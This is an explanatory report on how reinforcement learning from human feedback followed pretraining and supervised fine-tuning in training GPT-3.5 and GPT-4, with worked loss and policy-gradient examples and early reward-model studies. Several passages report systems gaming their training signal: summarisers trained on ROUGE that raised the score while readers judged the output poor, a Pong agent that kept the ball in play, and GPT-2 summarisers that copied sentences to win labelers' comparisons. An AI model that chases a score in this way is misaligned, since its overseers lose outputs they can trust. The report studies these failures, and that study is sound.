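# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the third training phase of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

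## What pretraining and supervised fine-tuning do

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. OpenAI built them in 2022 and 2023 and offered them to the public through its chatbot ChatGPT. It trained them in three phases. In pretraining, a neural network learned to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judged whole answers that the model had produced, and further training used their judgements as its objective. Pretraining and SFT use the same measure of error, and the argument for adding RLHF is based on what that measure leaves out.

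### Tokens and the next-token loss

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce text, the software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation. It can pick the most probable token every time, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce different continuations.

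The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-3.5, has 175 billion of them, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. Training needs a single number for how badly the current weights predict a text, and researchers call this number the loss. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens that follow it. The loss is then

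L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative sum, over all positions, of the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual token. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Pretraining has no separate prompt, so every token of a document serves as a target yₜ.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the text to predict is the four-token answer "It", "is", "Paris", ".". The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

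| Token | Probability before fine-tuning | −log p | Probability after fine-tuning | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole answer | 0.012 | 4.42 | 0.274 | 1.30 |

The last row multiplies the probabilities and adds the losses. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that these calculations are equivalent by the chain rule of probability, because the sum of the token losses is minus the logarithm of the probability of the entire answer. The loss therefore measures how probable the network makes the whole answer, as well as each token.

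In gradient descent, the training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss L, then moves each weight slightly in that direction. The probabilities at any position add up to 1, so raising the probability of "It" lowers the total probability of all other tokens, including "The", which could have started an equally good answer.

### What a base model does with a question

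A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives 5 to 50 trillion or more as common for recent models. A base model is very good at continuing documents, and it continues a question as it would the beginning of any other document.

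Goldberg (2023), in an essay on why language models might need reinforcement learning, lists several ways a base model may continue a question. It may answer the question, add further questions, or remark that the question is an important one that arose in some context. All of these are correct continuations because they all occur after questions in ordinary text.

Published samples from GPT-3 support his claim. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. It returned three more story assignments. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 produced four options lettered A to D, as in a multiple-choice exam. Asked why one should eat socks after meditating, it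 produced a mock-spiritual page of questions and answers. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to make a point but did not choose among the outputs, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the same models, includes a simpler case. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

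Better prediction would not prevent these outputs. Suppose that in the training documents a question is followed by an answer 40 per cent of the time, by another question 35 per cent of the time, and by commentary 25 per cent of the time (these shares, too, are invented). If the choice among the three is treated as a single prediction, the average loss is lowest, at 1.08, when the network assigns them probabilities of exactly 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A network that gave 0.90 to the answer and 0.05 to each of the others would be far more useful to someone with a question, but its average loss would be 1.84, making it the worse model under this objective. More data of the same kind, or a larger network, brings the probabilities closer to the frequencies in the documents. This fits the opening claim of Ouyang and colleagues that greater size does not inherently make a model better at following a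 user's intent. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, drew the same distinction in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that predicting the next word is very different from safely and effectively doing the task that a user wants done.

The same reasoning applies to wrong answers. According to *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, the web-scale training data includes correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, weak and strong reasoning, and self-contradictory statements. A wrong solution is therefore a plausible continuation of a math question if people make such mistakes often enough in similar documents.

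A base model may still have the answer, and a user can often get it by writing an opening that only an answer would complete. Xiao and Zhu give a template that consists of a sentence, then "Question: Is this sentence grammatically correct?", then "Answer:" and a blank. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* took the idea further and gave GPT-3 all its tasks as text, some with a few solved examples in front, without changing any weights. The method works, but the user has to guess what sort of document would contain the text they want, and Goldberg thinks it is inconvenient for anyone who just wants to ask something.

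### Supervised fine-tuning: the same loss on other data

In the pretraining documents, a question is not always followed by a good answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one remedy. People write or select examples, each a prompt with a good answer, and training continues from the pretrained weights with the same loss L. When the prompts are instructions ("summarise this article", "translate this sentence"), researchers call this instruction tuning. Xiao and Zhu illustrate it with one task, checking the grammar of a sentence, worded in three ways, because a varied set of examples helps the model handle instructions outside the set.

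In practice, supervised fine-tuning changes one part of the pretraining calculation. The program joins the prompt and answer into a single sequence and runs the network over all of it, but counts the loss only on the answer. In Xiao and Zhu's notation, the log-probability of a sequence with prompt x and answer y splits into log p(x) + log p(y | x), and the program sets the first term to zero. The model is therefore trained only to write what follows a prompt. In a conversation with several turns, the program counts the loss on all of the model's replies and skips the user's messages.

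In the invented example above, most of the loss before fine-tuning came from the first token. The base model gave "It" a probability of only 0.05 because so many other things could follow a question in a document. The remaining tokens were already fairly probable. After the model trains on enough examples in which an answer directly follows the question, that kind of opening becomes likely too. This may be why SFT needs so little data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, while GPT-3's pretraining used hundreds of billions of tokens. Xiao and Zhu describe a common view in the field that the model acquires its knowledge and most of the needed abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning activates them. The small datasets are consistent with that view but don't prove it.

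Lambert compares how two models complete the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. The comparison illustrates the change from continuing text to answering, but it cannot isolate the effect of SFT, because Tülu 3 was also trained on preferences and with reinforcement learning.

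### Policy, reward and the number of phases

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from scores. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. In each situation (the room temperature), the system takes an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward, a number that is positive when the room stays near the target. The rule that selects the action is called the policy, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward. For a language model, as Xiao and Zhu explain, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the distribution p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) that the same network already computes. SFT trains the model to make a supplied answer probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer to a supplied prompt, a person or a program scores it, and the objective is a high average score.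 The score usually comes once, at the end of the answer. Goldberg counts any training on an outside score as reinforcement learning, but many researchers reserve the term for particular techniques of working out which parts of an answer earned the score.

Researchers count the stages of training differently. The three phases in this report are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues also describe three steps, but they start with SFT, after pretraining, and split RLHF in two. They first train a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a score. They then use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score higher. Xiao and Zhu divide the whole development into two stages.

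| Training | Phase | Step in Ouyang and colleagues | Stage in Xiao and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | First | Starting point, without a number | Pretraining |
| SFT | Second | Step 1 | Alignment |
| Training of the reward model | Third | Step 2 | Alignment |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | Third | Step 3 | Alignment |

The term RLHF is also sometimes used more broadly. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT uses it to cover the written demonstrations as well as the rankings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) summarises the training as next-token prediction followed by fine-tuning with RLHF, and withholds further details of the method for competitive and safety reasons. "RLHF" in that summary may well include supervised fine-tuning. Developers have since added more stages, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify, so the three-phase scheme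 fits the generation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than current practice.

### What the loss does not express

Supervised fine-tuning changes the most probable continuation of a question from what usually follows questions on the web to what the writers of the examples wrote. Human judgement enters only when somebody writes or picks an example. After that, the loss depends only on how probable the network makes the chosen text, and it penalises equal shortfalls in probability equally, wherever they occur.

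Two models can have the same loss on the answer "It is Paris." The first begins with "It" or "The", each with probability 0.5, and always goes on to name Paris. The second always begins "It is", then gives "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 each. If every other token in the answer has probability 1, both models have a loss of 0.69. But the first is always right and the second is wrong half the time, which anyone who read a few answers from each would notice. The loss can't separate the models with a single written answer per prompt, but it would with many, because some writers would begin with "The" and none would write "Lyon".

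A related complaint is that imitation penalises a model for harmless departures from the demonstrator's wording. Goldberg is unconvinced, because supervised training works very well in practice. But there is some direct evidence that the loss doesn't always track people's opinion of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to get worse after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop, but people's ratings of the answers improved with further training.

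People can also judge answers they could not have written. As Lambert notes, it is easy to tell which of two poems is better but hard to write a masterpiece. A reader can see that an answer has drifted off topic, or prefer one explanation to another, without being able to point to the token that makes the difference. The loss L cannot express such a judgment of a whole answer, because it only measures how well the model predicts a given text. This raises the question of whether a model needs reinforcement learning to learn from these judgments.

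## Training on a score for the whole answer (2015 to 2017)

Suppose someone asks a language model, "How often should I water a cactus?", and the model can produce either of these answers:

- "Water it every two weeks in summer. In winter, once a month is enough."
- "Water it every two weeks in summer. Summer is also when many people travel. Flights are cheaper midweek."

The answer about flights has drifted off topic, even though each of its tokens plausibly follows the ones just before it. People write that many people travel in summer, and a remark about flights often follows a remark about travel.

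Suppose a demonstrator wrote the answer that stays on the cactus, and supervised fine-tuning uses it as the reference. After "summer." the next reference token is "In". If the network gives "In" a probability of 0.3, this position adds 1.20 to the loss, whether the remaining 0.7 goes to "During the winter, water it monthly" or to "Summer is also when many people travel". The loss depends only on the probability the network gives each reference token, so it has no term for staying on topic and doesn't use the answer about flights.

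*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which describes the network Google built for its translation service, makes the same criticism about translation. Training on the next-token loss does not explicitly encourage the network to rank one wrong output above another, because the training examples include no wrong outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Welleck (2025) calls the gap between probable and useful text "task mismatch".

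Next-token training can still teach a network to stay on topic if its demonstrations do, because the network sees the question and all the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *SEARNN*, a paper on training recurrent neural networks, notes that the loss is already sequence-level in the sense that it involves the joint probability of the whole sequence. A network that matched its demonstrators perfectly would drift off topic as often as they do. But no real network matches them perfectly, and the loss does nothing to steer the misplaced probability towards harmless paraphrases rather than off-topic text about flights.

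Some errors are confined to a single token. If the reference gives 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell and the model assigns more probability to "1979", the loss at that position directly penalises the mistake (assuming the year is one token), and replacing the token corrects the answer. Replacing one token can't correct the answer about flights. Its drift starts at "Summer", the first word of the second sentence, but whether that token was a mistake depends on what follows it. "Summer is also when it grows, so it needs more water then" opens with the same words and is a good answer.

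### Exposure bias

A second weakness of the next-token loss is that the network predicts from different text in training than in use. During training, it predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen others, a practice called teacher forcing. In use, there is no reference, so the network continues from tokens it has produced. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this discrepancy exposure bias and argued that it makes generation brittle because errors accumulate.

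Drifting off topic is a natural example of exposure bias. Once the model has written that many people travel in summer, it is continuing a text that no demonstrator wrote, and travel has become the likely subject of the next sentence. For illustration, if a model had a 2 per cent chance of leaving the topic at each sentence and never returned, about a third of its twenty-sentence answers would drift. Researchers still disagree about how much harm exposure bias does in practice.

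One remedy is to let the network practise on its own tokens. Data as Demonstrator (DAD) sometimes feeds the network its own previous prediction, but the target at each position is still the reference token. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reference "I took a long walk" and a model that has produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the method trains the model to produce "walk" a second time. Once a text departs from the reference, the reference's tokens are no longer reliable targets. A score for the finished text avoids this problem because it does not require the two texts to line up word by word.

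### The policy gradient

Write R(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. It might be 1 if the answer stays on topic and 0 if it drifts. The aim is to raise the average score of the answers the model produces, which is

J = Σ_y p(y | x) R(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. To improve J by gradient descent's mirror image, gradient ascent, the training program needs to know how J changes when each weight changes slightly. Write ∇ for the list of these rates of change, one per weight. The score of a given text does not depend on the weights, which only affect how probable the text is. Therefore

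∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇p(y | x)

No program can run through all possible answers. Ranzato and colleagues put the number at about Wᵀ, where W is the size of the vocabulary (10,000 or more) and T the length of the text (10 to 30 words in their tasks). The sum also can't be estimated by sampling as it stands, because ∇p is not a probability. The way out, which Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, derives step by step, is an identity from the chain rule of calculus. The derivative of log p is ∇p divided by p, so ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting gives

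∇J = Σ_y p(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log p(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇log p(y | x)]

where E stands for the average over answers drawn from the model. This is the policy gradient. The program can now estimate it by drawing a few answers, multiplying each answer's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging. Ronald Williams published the algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score multiplies each token's gradient. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same ∇log p, but with the reference answer instead of a sampled one and a fixed weight of 1 instead of the score. REINFORCE therefore trains the model to imitate its own answers in proportion to their scores.

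The formula contains no ∇R, so it works even when the score is not differentiable, as is the case for most useful scores. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the most probable text and its score unchanged, until at some point a word changes and the score jumps, so the score gives training no slope to follow. The policy gradient gets its slope from the probabilities, which change smoothly with the weights. It uses the score only as a number attached to a finished text, and that number can come from a word count, a test suite or a person who cannot explain their verdict.

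Suppose the model can give only three answers to the cactus question, and a reader scores each for staying on topic. The network assigns each answer a raw number called a logit, and the software turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient on an answer's logit is then p × (R − J), where p is the answer's probability, R is its score, and J is the average score, here 0.3.

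| Answer | Probability | Score | Gradient on the logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts to flights | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.435 |
| Stays on the cactus | 0.3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.374 |
| Drifts to deserts | 0.2 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.191 |

The last column shows the result of adding the gradient to each logit once, with a step size of 1. The average score rises from 0.30 to 0.374, even though the reader did not say which word was at fault or write a better answer.

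A real model produces logits for the next token at each position, not for a whole answer. When an answer scores badly, the update lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those in a good sentence such as "Water it every two weeks in summer". That sentence also opens answers that score well, so much of the undeserved decrease cancels out over many samples. Later methods try to divide the score more finely among the tokens.

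### What a baseline does

In practice the program draws one answer and updates on that answer alone, which gives a noisy estimate of the exact gradient in the table. With the scores above, both drifting answers score 0, so only the 30 per cent of draws that produce the good answer lead to an update.

The usual remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every score. The update becomes (R − b) ∇log p. If b is the average score, 0.3, an answer that scores 0 has a weight of −0.3, and the update makes that answer less likely. The next table lists the updates to the three logits, in the order flights, cactus, deserts.

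| Answer drawn | Chance | Update without a baseline | Update with b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts to flights | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.15, 0.09, 0.06 |
| Stays on the cactus | 0.3 | −0.50, 0.70, −0.20 | −0.35, 0.49, −0.14 |
| Drifts to deserts | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.09, −0.24 |
| Average | | −0.15, 0.21, −0.06 | −0.15, 0.21, −0.06 |

The average update is the same in both columns. Lambert gives the general proof. The baseline adds b times the sum of ∇p over all options, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline does reduce the variance of a single update, summed over the three logits, from 0.164 to 0.079, so the program needs about half as many samples for the same precision.

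A baseline also corrects for the difficulty of the prompt. In an example from Welleck, a summary and a mathematical proof each receive a score of 0.3. The expected score is 0.75 for the summary and 0.10 for the proof, so the update makes the summary less likely and the proof more likely.

The early systems computed their baselines differently. Ranzato and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the score. Google's system sampled 15 translations of each sentence and used their mean score as the baseline. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used the score of the summary the model produced by always choosing the most probable token, so a sampled summary gained probability only if it scored higher than that one.

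### The first experiments

Translation and summarisation were natural places to start, because researchers in both fields already scored whole texts automatically. BLEU, the standard score for translation, measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human translation, and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE-2, a common score for summaries, is the share of a reference summary's two-word sequences that also occur in the output. Both scores are based on counts of matches, so neither is differentiable.

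Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook, used these scores as rewards to train networks to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, translate subtitles of talks from German to English, and caption photographs. They could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. A network with random weights produces random words, which almost never score well, so there is almost nothing to reinforce.

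Their solution, MIXER, first trained the network to imitate text using the next-token loss. It then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each text, keeping the next-token loss for the rest, and extended REINFORCE backwards in stages until it covered the whole text. GPT-3.5's training also puts imitation before reinforcement, and the same reason applies: the policy gradient can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces.

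| Task and score | Next-token loss | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on every task when each system chose the most probable word at each step. DAD lets the network practise on its own words but has no score for the whole text, so the DAD column helps separate the two weaknesses of the next-token loss. In translation, DAD achieved most of MIXER's gain over ordinary training, which suggests that exposure bias was the larger problem there. For headlines, DAD did slightly worse than ordinary training, and the improvement appeared only with the whole-text score. This division is rough because the two methods also differ in other ways.

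In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce the noise in REINFORCE. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict the score a translation would eventually get if the model chose a given next word. On the same German-English data, their method raised BLEU from 19.33 to 21.66. To their surprise, REINFORCE with the critic's predictions as its baseline scored higher, at 22.24. PPO, the algorithm later used for InstructGPT, also relies on a network that predicts scores.

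Much of the gain disappeared when they used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations open and picks the most probable at the end. On an English-French dataset of more than 12 million examples, the gain with beam search was only 0.4 BLEU. They also noticed that training on sampled translations slowed progress on the training data but improved results on new data, as if it had made a small dataset more varied. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with the score.

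Other translation researchers pursued the same goal with a method called minimum risk training. The program draws a set of candidate translations, gives each an error, such as 1 minus its BLEU score, and minimises the average error weighted by the model's probabilities. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 20 candidates per sentence. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) explains that the method works with any error measure, differentiable or not. Training on a whole-text score therefore includes methods that are not called reinforcement learning.

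### Why BLEU and ROUGE were poor stand-ins for judgement

One reference headline in Ranzato and colleagues' data is "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action", which contains five two-word sequences. The invented headline "greece escapes bankruptcy without radical action" shares three of them and gets a ROUGE-2 score of 0.6, although it means the opposite. An editor would prefer "Athens faces insolvency unless it reforms drastically", a fair paraphrase that scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

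These faults did limited damage as long as researchers only used such scores to compare systems, since better systems tended to produce more matching phrases. Training on the score is riskier, because the policy gradient reinforces whatever raises it, including output that matches the phrases but not the meaning.

Ranzato and colleagues found that training their headline system on ROUGE-2 lowered its BLEU score. It scored 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the system trained only on the next-token loss and 9.32 for the one trained on BLEU. If both scores tracked the quality of a headline, training on one should not have made the other so much worse.

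Paulus and colleagues ran into the problem with longer summaries of news articles. Reinforcement learning alone raised ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the score, from 38.30 to 41.16, but readers rated the summaries low for readability and relevance, according to *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019). Paulus and colleagues had expected that a system might game the score, and they also trained a version on a weighted sum of the reward and the next-token loss, reasoning that a loss based on predicting human text would keep the output natural. This version had a lower ROUGE-1 score, 39.87, but readers preferred its summaries. *Answers Unite!* also found in its own experiments that training on ROUGE raised ROUGE but lowered scores based on whether a summary contained the answers to questions about the article.

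Google's translation system used a variant of BLEU adapted to single sentences as its reward. Training on it improved BLEU, but human ratings of the translations barely changed. The BLEU gain was small, so the raters may have been unable to detect it. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a higher score meant a better translation.

The failures come from the scores, not the policy gradient, which needs neither a reference text nor a count of matching words. A person could instead score each sampled answer 1 if it stays on topic and 0 if it drifts. But one pass over Ranzato and colleagues' headline data, with one sample per headline, takes 179,414 scores, and training needs many passes. A program can compute that many ROUGE scores quickly. Replacing them with human judgement required a way to predict that judgement at a similar speed, which is what the reward model came to be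 used for.

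## Learning the score from human comparisons (2017 to 2020)

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings before 2017, but only on fairly simple problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the system did. A reward model learned to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning used those predictions as the score.

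### Recognising what one cannot demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. One example is teaching a backflip to the Hopper, a robot that consists of a single jointed leg. Nobody can demonstrate the move, because nobody has a body like that, and it is unclear what formula would reward a backflip. But anyone can watch two clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

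Three processes ran at once. The policy controlled the robot, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the predicted reward. A program showed a person pairs of clips of the robot's behavior, each one to two seconds long. The person picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or skipped the pair if they couldn't compare them. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

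To test this, Christiano and colleagues also used tasks with a known score and hid the score from the system. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave nearly the same performance as training on the true score. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On one robotics task, people's judgements worked better than those of a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true score. This was probably because people had been told to favour a robot that stood upright, which was a useful hint.

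People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the reward model learned only from clips recorded at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, and kept the ball in play indefinitely. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to its training data, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the system's behaviour.

People can write demonstrations of text, so the argument for comparisons is that they take less effort, as in Lambert's example of the poems. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or creativity are also hard to capture in a single correct response. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that a model can learn even from a comparison in which both answers are wrong, as long as the labeler picks the better one. People can still judge badly,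 for example by choosing between two summaries in a hurry without reading the article closely.

### Why comparisons and not ratings

A labeler could also give each answer a mark out of ten, which in principle carries more information than a choice between two. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because they found that people could make them consistently much more easily. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on the true scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

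Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They first asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10, but even good labelers often used the scale differently. Many ratings also fell on the same few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The ratings drifted during training as well, because labelers adjusted to the changing output. Comparisons avoid the problem of labelers using the scale differently. If a generous labeler gives two summaries 9 and 8 and a strict one gives them 6 and 4, both prefer the first.

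Evidence from translation favors ratings. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports that five-point ratings were about as reliable as comparisons, easier to learn from, and better for reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) puts agreement between raters, after some filtering, at 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It also objects that the work on summaries and language models had promoted comparisons without evaluating their reliability. That is a little unfair to Ziegler and colleagues, who reported how often their labelers agreed on comparisons. But they gave no matching figure for ratings, so their case against ratings is based on experience rather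 than measurement. Ratings may have done better in translation because two translations of a sentence are often almost equally good, which makes the choice between them arbitrary even when both clearly deserve a 4.

Comparisons worked better than scores in recent experiments with AI models as judges. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), models judged descriptions of simulated landings. One judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs formed from its scores were ties, compared with 2.7 per cent of its direct rankings. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), AI judges matched the majority of human rankings 73 per cent of the time when they compared answers directly and 63 to 69 per cent when they scored each one separately. These results don't show whether people have the same difficulty with scores. Developers mostly train on comparisons.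 Some let labelers mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but according to Lambert they reduce this to a plain choice when they train the reward model.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison only identifies the better of two answers, while the policy gradient needs a number for each answer. Christiano and colleagues got this number from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that people choose between answers partly at random, with chances proportional to the exponentials of the scores. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

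P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how likely one is to beat the other.

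The reward model trains on the same principle as a language model, by minimising minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Here, what happened is the labeler's choice, so the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the answer that stays on the cactus and 0.2 to the one that drifts to flights. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the cactus answer is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeler picks the cactus answer and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeler picks the one about flights.

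The gradient pushes the preferred score up and the other score down, both by the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. The table shows one step of size 1, as if training could move the scores directly.

| Labeler's choice | Loss | New score, cactus | New score, flights | New predicted preference for cactus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | 0.31 | 1.47 | −0.07 | 0.82 |
| Flights | 1.31 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

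The expected choice changes each score by 0.27, and the surprising one changes each by 0.73. In a real network, training changes the weights, which also changes the scores of similar answers, so the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared.

The scores also come to reflect how much better one answer is than another, even though each labeler only picks one. If 73 out of 100 labelers prefer the cactus answer, the average loss is lowest when its score is about 1 higher than the other answer's. If 95 prefer it, the loss is lowest when its score is about 2.9 higher. If everyone prefers it, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and a single careless click for the other answer would then add a lot to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time. With this allowance, the predicted preference can't go above 0.95,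 and one comparison can't add more than 3.0 to the loss.

Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the labeler's choices as well as 1.2 and 0.2. This does not harm the policy gradient, because adding a constant to every score is equivalent to changing the baseline. Developers usually fix the constant by convention, for example by setting the average score to 0.

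A more serious limitation is that each answer gets only one number. If half the labelers like short answers and half like long ones, the model predicts that a short answer has a 0.5 chance of being preferred to a long one, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart. The method has remained standard nevertheless. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), which proposes better ways of choosing what to compare, calls Bradley-Terry modelling "a necessary foundation for reward estimation".

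### Smart copiers

Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from GPT-2, since scoring a text requires some understanding of language. They replaced the final layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that gives a single number. Labelers chose the best of four texts instead of two, so that each reading of the prompt yielded more information. The loss was again minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeler's choice.

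The method worked well for style. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's for 88 per cent of passages. They also preferred them 77 per cent of the time to those of a model rewarded by an automatic classifier, which had been trained on product reviews rather than on people's judgements of the continuations.

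Training models to summarize was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used about 60,000 human labels for each of two datasets, one of posts from the discussion site Reddit and one of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers strongly preferred the model's summaries to those written by people, but the researchers found that the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
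|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Whole sentences copied from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers", and the models did vary what they copied. On Reddit, 28 per cent of the summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2 per cent did when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this skill may not have come from the reward model.

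One advantage of copying is that a sentence lifted from an article usually remains true. The supervised model, trained on human-written summaries, paraphrased more but was accurate in only 8 of 30 cases on Reddit and 19 of 30 on news. It often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so to some extent the model trained on their comparisons learned what they had been asked to prefer.

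But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their labelers were not judging quality as the researchers had intended. A labeler can work quickly by mainly checking whether each sentence appears in the article. The agreement figures for Reddit summaries fit this explanation. With four options, random choices would agree 25 per cent of the time. Researchers agreed with each other 61 per cent of the time, labelers with each other 46 per cent, and researchers with labelers 38 per cent. The gap between the last two figures is small enough that it could be chance.

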